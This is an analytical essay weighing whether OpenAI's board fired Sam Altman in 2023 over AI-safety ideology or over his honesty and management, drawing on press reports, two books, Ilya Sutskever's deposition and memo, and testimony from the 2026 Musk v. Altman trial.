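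The two kinds of dispute are separate in principle, but they would have been hard to keep apart at OpenAI. The board's job was to make sure that a dangerous technology was developed responsibly, and it depended on Altman for much of what it knew. A director who feared catastrophe would probably be much more alarmed by a false statement about a safety check than a colleague who thought the checks were a formality. The quarrel Hao and Warzel described could therefore have affected how much dishonesty the directors would tolerate, even if none of them voted for a slower pace.

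This supports only a weaker version of their claim. Toner's complaints about the startup fund and her board seat were not about how fast OpenAI should release AI, so a director with no fear of AI could also have voted to fire Altman over them.

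## Documents and sworn testimony on why the board acted

On November 16, 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors held a 15-minute video call and voted one by one to fire Altman. Hao and Warzel did not know what the four had said to one another in the weeks before. Newspapers, then two books, and finally sworn testimony have since made much of it public. Nearly all the specific complaints concern Altman's honesty or his management, but several involve safety checks, and Sutskever clearly feared leaving Altman in charge of AGI.

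### The first reconstructions

The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for a December 2023 report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The reporters, using the same word as Hao and Warzel, called the firing the "culmination" of years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw profit and prestige in it. They also reported that the four directors believed Altman had been dishonest, but did not really explain how this belief was related to the tension.

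Some of their findings support the view that the board acted for ideological reasons. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking said some directors worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with making AI safe. Toner belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could destroy humanity.

Most of the directors' more specific grievances were different. In September 2023 Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and three people said the board was concerned that he was not sharing all his plans. The reported concern was about what Altman had told the directors, although someone who wanted AI to develop slowly might well dislike a chip project too. In October he promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people said Sutskever then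 told directors he might quit, but Sutskever's lawyer called this "categorically false". If the promotion helped turn Sutskever against Altman, his motive was partly wounded pride, which fits neither explanation very well.

The Washington Post reported the same month that complaints from senior employees had been a major factor in the board's decision. The employees described Altman as psychologically abusive and said he had caused delays. The complaint about delays fits poorly with the Atlantic article's thesis, because people who wanted OpenAI to slow down would be unlikely to object to them.

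In October 2023 a research paper by Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to provoke. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data at the time, and Altman told Toner the paper could cause problems. He accepted her offer to write the board an apology, then emailed executives that he had reprimanded her. The quarrel began over how cautious an AI company should be, but it became a question of trust when directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner.

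The Wall Street Journal found more ideology on the executives' side of this dispute. In a Slack channel that Sutskever could read, executives discussing Toner said the real problem was effective altruism and that OpenAI needed to shed its association with the movement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, argues that fear of AI catastrophe contributed to the firing only by giving Altman a motive for trying to remove directors. That probably goes too far, given what Sutskever told the board about AGI, but directors can fire someone for his conduct in an ideological fight rather than for his ideology.

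### Approvals that the safety board had not given

Two books published in 2025, Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, added many details. The Wall Street Journal printed an excerpt about the firing from *The Optimist*, which is about Altman. Both books describe trouble over the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to approve certain releases before launch.

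In Hagey's account, which thezvi summarizes, Altman told the directors that this body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. This may well be one of the incidents she meant in 2024 when she said, without giving details, that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes.

Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release without the joint body's approval. According to Windows Central, an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Altman's silence at the meeting is a stronger complaint than the test, since Microsoft ran the test and it is less clear how far he was to blame for it. Hao's excerpt, as quoted by Slashdot, also lists a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules among the matters on which the directors found that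 Altman "had not been forthcoming".

These incidents are the best evidence that the directors saw safety and trust as connected, but they do not show that the directors wanted OpenAI to release its products more slowly.

Hagey added that Altman gave tax reasons for owning the OpenAI Startup Fund, whereas OpenAI had publicly cited speed. Both reasons could be true, and neither is related to the dangers of AI.

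### Murati's part

Much of the case against Altman came from Murati. According to Hagey, Murati complained to the board that Brockman, who was supposed to report to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised her concerns with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she told him she would not share her feedback with the board.

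Sutskever had a related grievance. By Hagey's account, Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, that they could direct OpenAI's research, and the company lost months of work to the resulting confusion. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) summarizes Hao's book as treating Murati's and Sutskever's concerns as central to the firing. Murati, who ran the product side of the company, complained about how Altman managed people and what he told them. In these accounts, she did not object to selling AI.

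Sutskever went further, telling the three independent directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Sources familiar with his thinking told Hao that he believed Altman's behavior was slowing research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. Slashdot quotes Hao as writing that colleagues saw Sutskever as both a "boomer" and a "doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever. He therefore doesn't fit well into either of the two factions in her 2023 article. He seems to have wanted OpenAI to reach AGI sooner, under someone he trusted more.

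Sutskever's remark about the button is also the clearest case where the two explanations overlap. If he had not believed AGI was near, he might have tolerated Altman or left.

The directors' reliance on Murati helps to explain why they said so little after the firing. thezvi reads Hagey's account as showing that they kept quiet largely to protect her as a source. They did not even tell her why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's outside lawyer had also advised them to limit what they said in public. When about 15 executives demanded an explanation that Friday, the directors said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Without more detail from the board, the quarrel over AI safety was an obvious explanation, since employees knew about it and could describe it to reporters.

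### The 52-page memo

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025, in a deposition for Musk v. Altman. According to the transcript, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in the autumn of 2023 that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He told Molo that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

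He said he had already discussed these matters with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." He used self-deleting email to prevent leaks.

Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman and also sent it to the board. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that The New Yorker obtained internal documents for its April 2026 investigation and described about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman, with material from Slack and personnel files. The Brockman memo probably explains why this total is higher than the 52 pages of the Altman memo.

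The parts of Sutskever's memo that came up in the deposition were mostly about how Altman managed people. One section was headed "Pitting People Against Each Other", and another accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati for her feedback. Only one of the sections the lawyers discussed was about safety checks, and it also concerned Altman's dealings with colleagues. Its heading accused him of lying to Murati about "Jason's opinion" of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint safety body. Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior executive who handled legal matters, and the issue was whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had to go before that body.

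The memo is weaker as proof that these things happened. Sarah Eddy, who represented OpenAI and so had reason to discredit the memo, asked Sutskever where each allegation had come from. Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. She was also his source for a claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had heard that from Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever had also written, again relying on Murati, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. When Eddy asked why he had not checked this with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

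He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. He told Eddy that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety body, or whether Altman had wanted it to, although in 2023 he had thought he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but that secondhand knowledge could still be useful as "an invitation for further investigation". His memo had suggested people the directors might want to interview. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in haste.

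None of this means that Murati's information was false, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view. He also had little to gain from standing by the memo, because he still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value after he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But the accounts of the firing are not fully independent, because Hagey's book, Hao's book and the memo all rely to some extent on what Murati saw and kept. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT, the startup fund and the three enhancements matter partly because she knew without Murati's help what the board had and had not been told.

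### "At least a year"

Eddy also asked Sutskever how long he had been considering Altman's removal. He answered, "At least a year." A year before the vote, in mid-November 2022, OpenAI was about two weeks away from releasing ChatGPT.

A witness looking back two years can easily be off by a few weeks, so his answer does not prove that he wanted Altman gone before the launch. But if it is roughly right, he was thinking about it before ChatGPT's success could have changed much at OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot set off the struggle that led to the firing. According to Hagey, he started looking for a replacement later, during the trouble with Pachocki. He may have been unhappy with Altman for a long time before he began looking for a way to remove him.

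Sutskever's reasons in 2022 could still have been ideological. By Hao's account, he was burning effigies of a deceitful AI as early as that September. ChatGPT may also have hardened his view. Hetzner and Ivanova describe Hao's argument that the launch derailed Sutskever's plans by setting off a rush of funding that he could not control and that strengthened Altman. So the date weakens the article's account of ChatGPT's role more than it weakens the idea that Sutskever's fear of AI mattered.

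He also said he had been waiting to act until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. He said "planning" would be the wrong word for the period before that, because removing Altman was not feasible. If those directors had stayed, the same quarrels over products and safety might well have continued through 2023 without a firing. The change in the board's membership explains the timing at least as well as a worsening conflict does.

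### How united were the four directors?

Sutskever's testimony also makes it hard to see the four directors as one faction. He said he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman. He considered Toner's paper praising Anthropic "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he told people he supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to fire Altman.

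The directors apparently disagreed again that weekend. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has disputed his recollection.

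The proposal to give OpenAI to a rival known for its caution is not a good guide to why the independent directors had fired Altman, because it came after the vote. If they were willing to go through with it, that would be some evidence of an ideological aim. But OpenAI's executives had just threatened to quit, and a board in that position might talk to any competent AI company that could take over.

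Sutskever identified Toner as the director who had said, as the employees' letter alleged, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. He also misjudged how employees would react to the firing. He denied Hagey's account that he had expected them to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". If he had believed he was acting for one half of a bitterly divided company, he would probably have expected a stronger reaction.

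### The trial

In May 2026, the jury in Musk v. Altman heard from most of the main participants. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission, and his lawyers used the firing to portray Altman as untrustworthy.

Toner testified by video that the board's action began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She repeated that the directors had learned of ChatGPT from social media and said she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported.

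McCauley also testified about the decision. On May 7, the day after they saw Toner's recorded testimony, jurors watched recorded testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" from another former director, probably McCauley. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reports that this director had voted to remove Altman because of his pattern of deception.

Murati's testimony was the most useful addition because she could describe firsthand some of what Sutskever had only passed on. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts her testimony that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board.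 This closely matches the memo's charge about GPT-4 Turbo and partly supports the facts that Musk's lawyer had asked Schizer to assume. It does not establish whether the model ever had a proper safety review, and Sutskever could not answer that question.

Testifying on May 11, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo, including its charge of lying. He said the lying was costing OpenAI trust and productivity. He testified that he later signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

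Altman took the stand the next day. Molo began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?", and Altman replied, "I believe so." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Molo said people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." He said he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. These answers are about his character in general and are little help in judging any particular incident.

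Altman also testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He was explaining his resistance to Musk, but Sutskever had come to think much the same about Altman.

Witnesses said little about a struggle between advocates of faster and slower AI development, but the trial was unlikely to bring out such testimony. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence of deceit, and when Molo asked what one of his expert witnesses could discuss, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him that existential risk was outside the scope of the case. Toner's account carries more weight than the lack of testimony from others, because she described the board's reasons in her own words and had no obvious motive to hide a concern for safety that she had expressed openly for years.

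On May 18 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to the board, or whether the board fired him for that reason.
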